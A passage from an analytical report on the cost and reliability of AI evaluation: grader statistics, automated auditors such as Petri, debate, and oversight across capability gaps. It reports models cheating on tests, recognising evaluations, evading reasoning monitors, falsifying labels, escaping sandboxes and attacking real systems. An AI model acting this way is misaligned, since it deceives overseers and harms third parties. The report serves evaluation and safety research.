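Both the rule of three and the forecasts assume that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini insist on this condition even for conventional software, because the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't show how well the method works when use changes. They expect attackers to adapt to a model, and users to use it in new settings as its capabilities change. Old samples of use therefore become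 less representative as a model becomes more capable.

An investigation by Anthropic (2026) shows how much the failure rate can depend on the mix of situations. Anthropic searched for cases where its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It found four incidents, involving seven runs, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others of similar severity. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulated hacking exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to real systems because the exercise was a simulation.

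Both rates can be right because the overall rate depends on how often the dangerous situation arises. If a model fails 80% of the time in a situation that makes up one in a million trials, and never fails elsewhere, its overall failure rate is 0.8 in a million. If the same situation makes up 1% of real use, the rate is 0.8%, which is 10,000 times as high. Three million clean trials from the original mix would accurately measure the failure rate for that mix, but not for real use.

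Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real, so repeating them any number of times would not have exposed the problem. Short tests can also miss a failure that appears only in long runs, and the runs in the incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Extra runs don't help when a model recognises a test and behaves better in it, because they only measure the better behaviour more precisely.

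## Automated graders and auditors

Three thousand trials produce 3,000 transcripts. If each takes half an hour to read and the reader is paid $100 an hour, the reading costs $150,000, five times as much as running the trials at $10 each. Developers therefore give much of this work to an automated grader, a model that scores another model's outputs. An automated auditor is a model that also designs the tests, runs them and reports what it finds.

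Automated grading provides the strongest case for a low growth exponent in human labour. Models can read any number of transcripts in parallel, and each generation does it better. If people only have to spot-check the results, their effort might stay roughly fixed while the number and length of the trials grow.

### Correcting a grader with a few human labels

A grader makes mistakes, but people can estimate how far they distort the average and correct for it:

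1. The grader scores 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them.
2. Experts label another 200 answers chosen at random, and the grader scores the same 200. The experts pass 75% and the grader passes 82%.
3. The grader was too generous by 7 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 73%.

The correction works on average even if the grader is poor, but a poor grader adds so much noise that the 10,000 extra scores are worth little. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any unbiased correction can achieve when each answer simply passes or fails. It makes the human labels worth at most

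1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the true ones.

| Correlation ρ | Most that each human label can be worth | Labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 98 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 20 |

These limits hold even with an unlimited supply of machine scores, so having the grader score more answers can't improve on them. A high rate of agreement also doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a grader that passes every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time but provides no information about which answers are correct.

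Developers often want to show that a model's failure rate is below some threshold, and *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this. Suppose the threshold is 25%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 10% of good answers. The grader would then flag 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the threshold. The developer has to subtract a margin from that 30% because the grader's error rates are themselves estimates. With 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, and 10,000 machine labels, the margin is about 5 points, so the model passes if the grader flags fewer than 25% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. With the 100 human labels alone, the model would need a failure rate below about 18%, so the 10,000 machine labels gain the developer one point. Unlimited machine labels would reduce the margin by less than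 another tenth of a point, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample.

Better statistical methods help a little. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), Shen, Balashankar and colleagues limit the grader's estimated error rates to plausible ranges and treat answers separately according to the grader's confidence. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

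Testers can't simply reuse the correction for the next model either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a grader's error rates may differ between the models it scores, so comparisons between models are less reliable than a score for one model. A developer who wants to guard against this needs fresh human labels for each release.

### The factor-of-two limit

A new model may be better than its grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the model, the squared correlation ρ² in the formula is at most 0.5. The grader can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

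For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a grader judges 90 of the answers correctly. If the grader misses five of the model's ten errors and wrongly fails five good answers, half of the answers it fails are good. The correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones is only 0.44, and using it reduces the number of human labels needed by 20%. If it averaged one mistake per 100 answers, again split evenly between the two kinds, the reduction would be 89%.

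The proof has several conditions:

- Each answer passes or fails. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to graders that give probabilities, though only for the standard method of correction.
- The experts label a random sample of answers.
- The grader is right at least half the time, and no more often than the model succeeds at its task.

In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the best possible gain was nearly always below two. The main exception was when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Sometimes the gain was well below two even when the grader was stronger than the model it graded. The tests used 2024 models, but the limit depends on the grader's accuracy relative to the graded model's, so it applies equally when both are stronger.

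Using a weaker grader without correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 10 more. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so A's 15 errors are marked correct and it scores 95. B makes only 10 errors and scores 90, although it is the better model. Dorner and colleagues found that real rankings don't reverse this neatly, but using Llama 3 70B as the grader, which answered 79% of MMLU correctly, still badly scrambled the order of the ten best models.

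The limit can apply to safety tests even when the grader is more capable than the model it grades. For these tests, the theorem compares the grader's accuracy with the share of the model's responses that are safe. If the model behaves safely 99.9% of the time, the limit applies to a grader that is right 99% of the time. If that grader catches 99% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the safe runs, its correlation with the truth is about 0.3, and using it saves only 9% of the human labels.

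Testers can avoid this by reading every transcript the grader flags instead of sampling at random. In 100,000 runs with 100 failures, this grader would flag 99 failures and 999 safe runs, so people would read about 1,100 transcripts instead of 100,000. But they would still need to know how many failures the grader had missed. If they read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate among the other unflagged runs below 0.1%. That would still allow for almost 100 missed failures, about as many as the grader had found. The number of flagged transcripts also grows in proportion to the number of runs, unless the grader's rate of false alarms falls.

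### When checking is easier than answering

The best reply to the factor-of-two limit is that a grader can be better than the model at checking a task without being better at doing it. A program that checks formal proofs, for example, makes almost no mistakes. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this exception. If a grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, their limit becomes 2/ε, so a grader that makes one-tenth as many mistakes could make each label worth up to 20.

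For other tasks, the information given to the grader matters a great deal. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three graders the same outputs with and without the source material. In one example, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system had replied that its sources didn't say. A grader that hadn't seen the sources found nothing wrong with this reply in three attempts. Once it saw them, it pointed to the passage that gave a price per square foot.

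On a set of factual claims, the three graders had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it, where 50% is chance. The graders' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but the least accurate grader with the source was much more accurate than the best grader without it. On the benchmark where Kumar and colleagues tried shortening the source, the most relevant 11% was enough to find 98% as many errors as the whole. A developer can therefore improve grading considerably by supplying the source, without more human labels or a stronger grader. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from their theory failed, so their measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

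Reference answers improved grading where a question had only one correct answer, but worsened it for news summaries, which can be good in many ways. Adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed 82% of the precision the article had provided. Much of what testers want to know about an agent is closer to the summary case, because there are many acceptable ways to carry out a long task.

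*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys graders that reach a verdict through explicit checking steps instead of only reading the material they receive. An agent that can run the code or look up a source has an advantage over the model that produced the work, but it uses more computing than a single reading. It may also need to be shielded from the model's own account of the work. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), Ravideshik and Kejriwal asked models to grade decisions about whether entries in two databases referred to the same thing. When the graders could see the decision, their ability to tell correct decisions from incorrect ones ranged from good to far worse than chance. The same models matched biomedical entries very well when they had to do it without seeing a decision.

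Reversing the displayed decision changed the score by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53% to 99% of cases, and stronger models changed their scores more. Some change is appropriate because the graders were supposed to score the decision. Matching database entries is also a narrow task. Still, an agent's transcript usually ends with its own claim of success, so testers would be wise to check whether their grader relies on it.

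### Graders that share mistakes

If one grader isn't accurate enough, testers can ask several and take a vote. This works well when their errors are independent. If they aren't, n graders provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, where r is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used this formula to measure panels that chose the better of two responses.

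| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth this many independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten graders built from five small open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models come from different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of such graders would provide less information than two independent ones. Adding small models to the panel gives more independent information, but the majority vote was more accurate with the three frontier models alone (93.3%) than with the small models added (91.5%). On a set of pairs about safety, the frontier models' average accuracy was only 71%.

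*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Using one model's answers as the key to grade the others overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors are also correlated with those of a different kind of model built for making decisions, and that the correlation persists with more expensive versions.

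Improving graders may therefore not be enough for them to keep pace with the models they test. Better graders make fewer errors, but a growing share of those errors are ones that other graders, and possibly the model under test, would also make. Agreement among graders is then weak evidence that they are right on the hardest cases, so testers still need human labels for those cases.

Larger panels also need more of those labels. Seven graders that each pass or fail an answer can produce 128 patterns of votes, and learning what each pattern means takes human labels for that pattern. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared learning from these patterns with simpler ways of combining the scores. The simpler ways had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

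### One audit with Petri

Grading starts once somebody has built a test, and Anthropic points out that a test can soon lose its value if it leaks into training data. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that automates much of the work of testing behaviour. One of its published examples shows how an audit runs:

1. A researcher decides what to look for, in this case whether a model would disable its own oversight.
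2. The researcher describes the scenario in a paragraph, called a seed instruction. The auditor is to play a hospital administrator who asks the model to review a patient's case. The files will include a memo revealing that managers shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and the model will be able to switch off the monitoring.
3. The auditor writes the model's instructions, invents the tools and files it needs, and starts the conversation. When the model opens a file or runs a command, the auditor makes up the result.
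4. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. A grader extracts the important passages from the transcript, then scores it on 36 scales, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.
6. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed instruction.

Only the first, second and last steps need a person, and none of them takes longer as the number of conversations grows. Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models with five auditors, which produced 7,770 transcripts. Five graders scored each transcript. At half an hour per transcript, one person would have needed nearly 3,900 hours to read them all once, or about two years of full-time work.

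Models also do badly at the steps that humans handle. Anthropic found that current models were not especially good at coming up with the main idea for a scenario, though they could write many variations on one seed instruction. Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, built obviously artificial scenarios or gave up after one refusal. Anthropic improved this by reading transcripts and rewriting the auditor's instructions, but still called the result imperfect. It also advises users to check the grader against a small set of transcripts they have reviewed by hand.

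People have had to keep adding scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released three and a half months later, added 70 scenarios and introduced measures to make tests harder for models to recognise. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that a third version followed in May, when a non-profit took over the tool's development.

### How well auditors find what is there

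Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and the software works out what would count as an example, invents scenarios, plays them out with the model and scores the results. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to produce tests of four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models, for a total of 19,200 conversations. Apollo had reported taking months to build a single high-quality suite. The suites may not be equally thorough, but this comparison is still the best evidence that automation can greatly reduce the labour of building tests.

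Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom in two ways. They first gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, and compared each with an ordinary copy of the same model. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the odd behavior was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. They then scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of 11 graders, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75.

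With only 40 transcripts, the true value for Claude Opus 4.1 could plausibly lie between about 0.75 and 0.92. If the formula for pass-or-fail scores applied roughly here, each human label would be worth between two and seven. The figure may also be too high, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the grader's instructions by studying the mistakes of the two models that ranked highest.

Results also depend on which model is the auditor. For one planted oddity, most auditors found a difference of about 6 points out of 10 between the altered model and the ordinary one, but GPT-5 found a difference of only 1. A developer who had used GPT-5 alone might have concluded that there was little to find. Gupta and colleagues knew that GPT-5 had missed something because they had planted the oddity themselves, but a developer auditing a real release can't check the auditor this way.

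Both checks looked for behaviour that somebody had already described, which is much easier than finding a failure nobody has thought of. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, yet its pre-release tests never included the hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A person still had to think of that scenario, even though describing it would have taken a paragraph and Petri made it easy to run.

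Automated researchers also try to fix the failures. In an August 2026 study, they mitigated all ten target failures. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. A list of targets also leaves out any failure that nobody has identified. Showing that a fix works still requires a trustworthy evaluation.

### Debate as a way to fix the number of human judgements

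Longer tasks are harder for people to judge. A person can spot-check a 20-minute job but may be unable to tell whether a month of research is sound. Debate is a proposed remedy in which two models argue about an answer and a person judges a small part of the dispute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, analyse it mathematically. In the simplest version, the task is a long computation in which some steps depend on human judgement:

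1. The first model gives its answer and writes out the result of every step.
2. The second model names one step that it claims is wrong.
3. A person checks only that step, and the verdict decides the debate.

If the first model is honest, it wins whichever step its opponent picks. If its answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the opponent wins by naming it. A computation of a million steps therefore takes as many human judgements as one of a thousand (a growth exponent of 0), although the models' own work grows with the task. The honest model can win with a reasonable amount of computing even if its opponent has far more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human judgements that vary at random, as long as small errors in individual judgements can't change the final answer much.

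The proof assumes that the honest model can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano had described in 2020 how this could fail, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest model presents an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The honest model may correctly reject the conclusion, but if it has to guess which step is false, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. It can't win by pointing out that such a long argument could contain an error, because that is also true of long arguments that are sound.

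In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a way round this. The second model estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than having to find the flaw, and the first model has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. The guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on very small changes in these probabilities. A fixed number of human judgements has therefore been proven to be enough only for an idealised class of tasks, and it is unclear how much real research falls into that class.

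### Oversight across a capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes when the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees. They had language models of different strengths play four games against one another, and fitted curves relating success in each game to general ability. They expressed ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91% against their opponent.

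| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor planted in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The overseers' chances fall further as the gap widens. These games are simplified, and the overseers were models rather than people with time and tools, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to an actual release. The differences between the games may be more informative, because overseers succeeded far more often in debate than in the others. This suggests that the form of oversight can matter as much as the size of the gap.

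The results also support part of the optimistic case. Since success depends on the gap between the overseer and the model it oversees, a developer might keep that gap steady by having each generation of models oversee a slightly stronger one. But an early error could carry through to every later step, and people would still have to decide whether to trust the first overseer. A developer could also close the gap by letting a new model grade itself, but then the grader would be as untested as the model.

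### Which human work stays fixed

A simple formula helps to separate the human work that automation can hold fixed from the rest:

human hours = questions × labels per question × hours per label

The number of labels needed per question doesn't have to grow with capability. Without a grader, measuring a pass rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 random labels for any model. A grader that is no more accurate than the model reduces that number by at most half, but the reduction is much larger if answers are easy to check. Graders therefore reduce the number of labels at each level of capability but don't change the growth exponent, unless they improve relative to the models they grade.

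Without automation, the human labour of running conversations, writing variations on a scenario and giving each transcript a first reading would grow in proportion to the number of trials. Automation can hold this labour nearly fixed by shifting the work to computers. The amount of computing needed still grows, because a grader has to read longer transcripts as tasks get longer.

The time each label takes is harder to limit. A grader that picks out the key passages makes a transcript quicker to check, and debate might one day make the checking time independent of the task's length. For now, an expert needs more time to settle a disputed case when the work is long. The number of questions also grows whenever a new ability creates a new way to fail, and people still have to think of most of the scenarios.

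If the number of questions and the hours per label both double each time capability rises eightfold, human hours rise fourfold, so they grow as capability to the power of about 0.67. A grader that halves the number of labels people must provide would halve those hours but leave the exponent unchanged. A form of debate that kept the hours per label constant would reduce the exponent to 0.33, and the remaining growth would depend on how quickly new questions arise.

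## Cheating, recognition of tests and containment

An AI model can find a way to score well on a test without doing the task, recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or act on real systems outside the test. Chip verification has none of these problems, and a chip gives the same output for the same input whether or not an engineer is testing it. The record of chip verification is therefore no basis for estimating how much effort these problems add to AI evaluation.

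### One set of runs, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR counts behaviour as cheating if it raises the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

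| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. If testers count cheating as failure, they assume, without knowing, that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. If they count it as success, they credit the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

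Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, solves it once, fails once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 50% if those attempts are excluded, which leaves only two. If this happens on most of the longest tasks, the scoring rule determines whether the fitted curve drops to 50% within the suite's range of task lengths or far outside it.

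Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Whether cheating counts as failure or success also affects any growth exponent based on the horizon. If evaluation effort had grown tenfold since GPT-4, the exponent would be 0.44 with cheating counted as failure and below 0.28 with it counted as success.

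METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its own measurement contributed little.

### The work that cheating adds

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspect runs, and its reviewers then decide the scores. In a hypothetical evaluation, 1,000 runs at $10 each cost $10,000. If 200 of them are flagged and two people each spend half an hour on every flagged run, the review takes 200 hours. At $100 an hour, it costs $20,000, twice as much as the runs. The labour grows with the number of flagged runs and the length of their transcripts.

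Testers also have to repair the task or its scorer, or the next model can exploit the same flaw. A repair lasts, so they have to fix each flaw only once. But a stronger model may find flaws that weaker ones missed, and new tasks come with flaws of their own.

Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. These tasks resemble tests in that software scores the model's attempts. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. People had to check each flag, and they sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms.

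It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article, gives GPT-5.4's horizon as 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. That is a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol a few months later. But on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, the highly capable Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest probability of cheating, at 11%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Differences this large suggest that a model's training matters at least as much as its capability.

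A model that rarely cheats leaves fewer runs to review, but testers need more than one test to establish that it rarely cheats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hacking exercise with very hard problems and decoy systems that the model was not supposed to touch. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But AISI found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs of a different simulated exercise.

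AISI reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4% (2 of 500) by changing the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. Rewording instructions takes much less work than reviewing the extra transcripts, but the lower rate doesn't measure how Astra would behave for a user who gives vaguer instructions.

### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Another model reads each chain of thought and flags those that mention the possibility of a test. The measured rate is the share of runs flagged.

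This rate misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, and a flag doesn't show that the recognition affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI therefore also counts runs in which reasoning about oversight seems to lead to the behaviour, though it acknowledges that this judgement can't establish the cause.

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported an early and very open case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers during a sycophancy test that it thought they were testing it. Awareness of being tested can also grow during a single model's training, and its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

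The GPT-6 Astra card allows two comparisons between models. OpenAI replayed its staff's real coding work with each model, and Apollo Research tested for deception in scenarios it designed.

| Model | Test | Runs with written awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replayed work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replayed work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
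| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

### What testers could not conclude

In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed a high rate of awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for its tests, with access to Astra's chain of thought for two of them. Apollo had reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4.6. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, quotes Apollo's judgement that it could learn little without "substantial further experiments".

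A simple model shows how much misbehaviour recognition can hide. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate f when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the tests, testers will observe a rate of

f × (1 − a)

An observed rate of 0.17% then means a true rate of 0.34% if the model recognises half the tests, but 17% if it recognises 99% of them. More runs can't show which is right.

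Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in it. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI didn't know how much this influenced Astra, and was running further experiments to find out.

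A model that tries to game a test can also be wrong about what the test measures. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol made this mistake in about 70% of the samples in which it tried to game the result of one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging. Its score then reflects the mistake and is hard to interpret as a measurement of anything else.

### Realistic tests and internal states

OpenAI's replay makes a test harder to recognise by basing it on real work:

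1. It takes a past coding task by one of its employees, including the conversation and the files.
2. It keeps the conversation fixed up to the last turn, which the new model then writes.
3. Another model imitates the tools and returns plausible results.
4. A monitor classifies any misbehaviour by type and severity.

OpenAI did this for 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed a model the original and the replayed version and asked which was real. It chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

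This kind of test needs little extra human labour as the number of runs grows, because nobody has to write scenarios. It needs computing power for the tool simulator and the monitor as well as the model under test. It also needs records of real work, which outside testers rarely have. Those records come from people's use of earlier models, and OpenAI warns that its internal traffic differs from outside use.

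Testers can also discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. If a is the share of runs discarded, they need 1/(1 − a) times as many runs to keep the same number of usable ones, which is twice as many if the model shows awareness in half of the runs and ten times as many if it does in 90%. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which Astra or Sol showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't write down still could.

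Inspecting a model's internal states might reveal that it recognizes a test without saying so. Researchers look for patterns in the numbers the network computes that correspond to a belief such as "this is a simulation". Anthropic is using such methods to investigate its 2026 incidents, along with reruns in which it changes one feature of the environment at a time. It gives no cost for this work, but the inspection requires specialists and access to the model's internals, which developers seldom give to outsiders.

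METR reached a similar conclusion about access. It found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because the misbehaviour suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It thinks testers can't settle this with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. OpenAI has since announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

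### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Most measurements of awareness and many checks for cheating depend on a readable chain of thought. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from what it can see of Astra than of GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them almost empty. The gap narrows when Astra reasons at greater length.

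Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary questions with an added instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with this much control could keep signs that it recognizes a test out of its reasoning, so a lower measured rate in future would not necessarily mean that models recognize tests less often.

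Astra could evade monitors built to detect sandbagging when OpenAI told it to underperform on purpose. This threatens the reliability of capability tests as well as behaviour tests. However, Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI found no evidence that it can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Monitors also work better when they can see a model's actions. In a sabotage test, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that saw the whole run.

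Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that reuses the same layers of the network and can do more computation without producing any text, alarmed several safety experts. They were less worried about Astra itself than about what would happen if other developers extended the technique. OpenAI is quite confident that its changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But it expects that similar declines in future generations would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

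### Models that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

The disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in six of them:

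- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a company's database, which held several hundred rows of real data.
- In one run, harmful software published by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems, and the model gained access to a security company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an unreleased research model compromised another company's application.

A later, larger search found a fourth incident. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the outside tester's environment was misconfigured and left the internet open, so the models had not broken out of anything. Misconfigured evaluations at Meta and Google also let models reach real systems. AISI, however, had left the internet open on purpose in its exercise of 122 runs.

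In these incidents, models mistook real systems for part of a test, which is the opposite of evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was not. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. The research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic is cautious about treating this as progress because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

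Realism and containment can conflict. A sealed environment is safer, but a model may recognise it as a test more easily, and testers can't see how the model behaves with internet access. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how testers should weigh the two.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. Internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause, but external tests of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and Anthropic announced their return on 31 August. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by about a quarter in the 39 days between those dates. Outside testers lost more time than METR usually needs to measure a model's time horizon.

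### One-off investment or recurring cost

The practices that Anthropic now asks of outside cyber testers are a mixture of lasting investments and work that they have to repeat.

| Practice | When testers pay for it |
|---|---|
| Build a hardened environment without internet access | Mostly once, then upkeep |
| State what is out of bounds, and confirm that the task can be solved | Once per task |
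| Verify that the environment is sealed | Before every evaluation |
| Have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision | Before every evaluation |
| Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time | Throughout every run |

The misconfigurations were easy to prevent, and the same precautions will protect tests of many later models. The exponent relating this part of the effort to capability should therefore be near zero. The Hugging Face incident is more worrying because the isolation itself failed. A stronger model may escape an environment that contained a weaker one, so testers will sometimes have to rebuild it. They can use strong models to find its weaknesses first, but that takes computing and supervision each time.

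A monitor has to read everything in a run, so its computing needs probably grow about as fast as the run's tokens, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. Human labour can grow far more slowly. One person would need about 35 years to read 141,006 transcripts at half an hour each, but Anthropic identified all three incidents by the day after its review began.

Staffing records look more like a surge than steady growth, but they cover much more than evaluation. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. It still concluded that its security had to keep growing with its systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September 2026. If horizons grew fourfold in those eight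 months, the exponent relating this work to horizon length is about 0.4. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident, so part of the rise may be a one-time response.

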